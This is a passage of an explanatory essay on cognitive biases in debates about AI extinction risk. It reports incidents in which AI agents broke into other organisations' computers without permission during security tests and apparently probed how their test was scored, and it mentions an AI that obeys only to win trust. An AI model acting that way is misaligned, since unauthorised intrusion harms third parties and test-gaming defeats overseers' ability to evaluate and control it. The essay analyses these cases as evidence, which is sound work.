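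In the podcast study, executives' odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about a third lower than academics', though the difference was only marginally significant. Executives were no more likely than academics to reach an optimistic conclusion. Financial interest could explain the difference, but people worried about AI may also be less likely to run AI companies.

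Researchers could measure some of the biases on Critch's list in the people he suspects. He thinks optimism bias may lead developers to believe their own systems are safer than other companies'. If staff at five companies ranked all five companies' systems for safety, and each group put its own first, at least four groups would be wrong. This would be much better evidence than experiments on other subjects. Those experiments mostly concern misfortunes such as car accidents and divorce, which happen to some people and not others, so they may not apply to a disaster that would kill everyone.

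Davies and Roy-Stang propose a test for the illusion of control. People would play a game with several AI partners, one of which follows instructions every time, another 90% of the time, another 80%, and so on. They would then rate how much control they had over each. If people gave the 80% partner nearly the same rating as the perfect one, researchers would know the direction of the bias and have some idea of its size. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that the test wouldn't cover an AI that obeyed only to win its user's trust.

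Even a clear result would only describe people playing a game. A critic applying it to a company would still have to ask what its engineers believe they control and whether they are right.

### Direct evidence from 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers without permission during security tests. In one case, the organisation under attack announced the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies later paused some of their work.

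These incidents are directly relevant to the charge that people learned their fears from films, because critics can no longer say that AI systems act outside their authorised limits only in fiction. Someone who first learned from a film to worry that AI systems could do this was still right that they could.

The incidents also support a claim behind the charge that low estimates reflect an illusion of control, since the developers had less control over their agents than they thought. But the cause may have been ordinary bad engineering. Anthropic, for example, said it had set up its tests incorrectly, which people can do without any illusion of control. The decision to pause some work is also evidence against the charge that developers always press on with a failing plan.

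METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That conclusion fits LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, but it also fits his opponents' view that a system can do harm without such a desire, because breaking into a computer can be useful for almost any goal.

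None of this establishes how likely extinction is. The agents broke into some computers, and people found out and responded. For AI to cause extinction, it would have to do far more damage and keep doing it while people tried to stop it. The incidents provide little evidence about whether a more capable system could do that.

How much they should change someone's estimate depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose that two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and both thought that incidents like these were 90% likely to come first if a catastrophe was on the way. One of them expected early agents to be unreliable in any case, and gave the incidents a 60% chance even if there was no catastrophe to come. Her estimate should rise only slightly:

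(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

The other thought such behaviour belonged in films and gave it only a 10% chance if there was no catastrophe to come:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

He might object that 32% is far too high, and that he had misjudged how often harmless systems do such things. He could be right, but he would be changing his assumptions after seeing the result, and hindsight bias could persuade him that he had expected the incidents all along. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that people write down their forecasts and reasons in advance and review them later. If both sides did this before the next incident, they could compare what each had expected.
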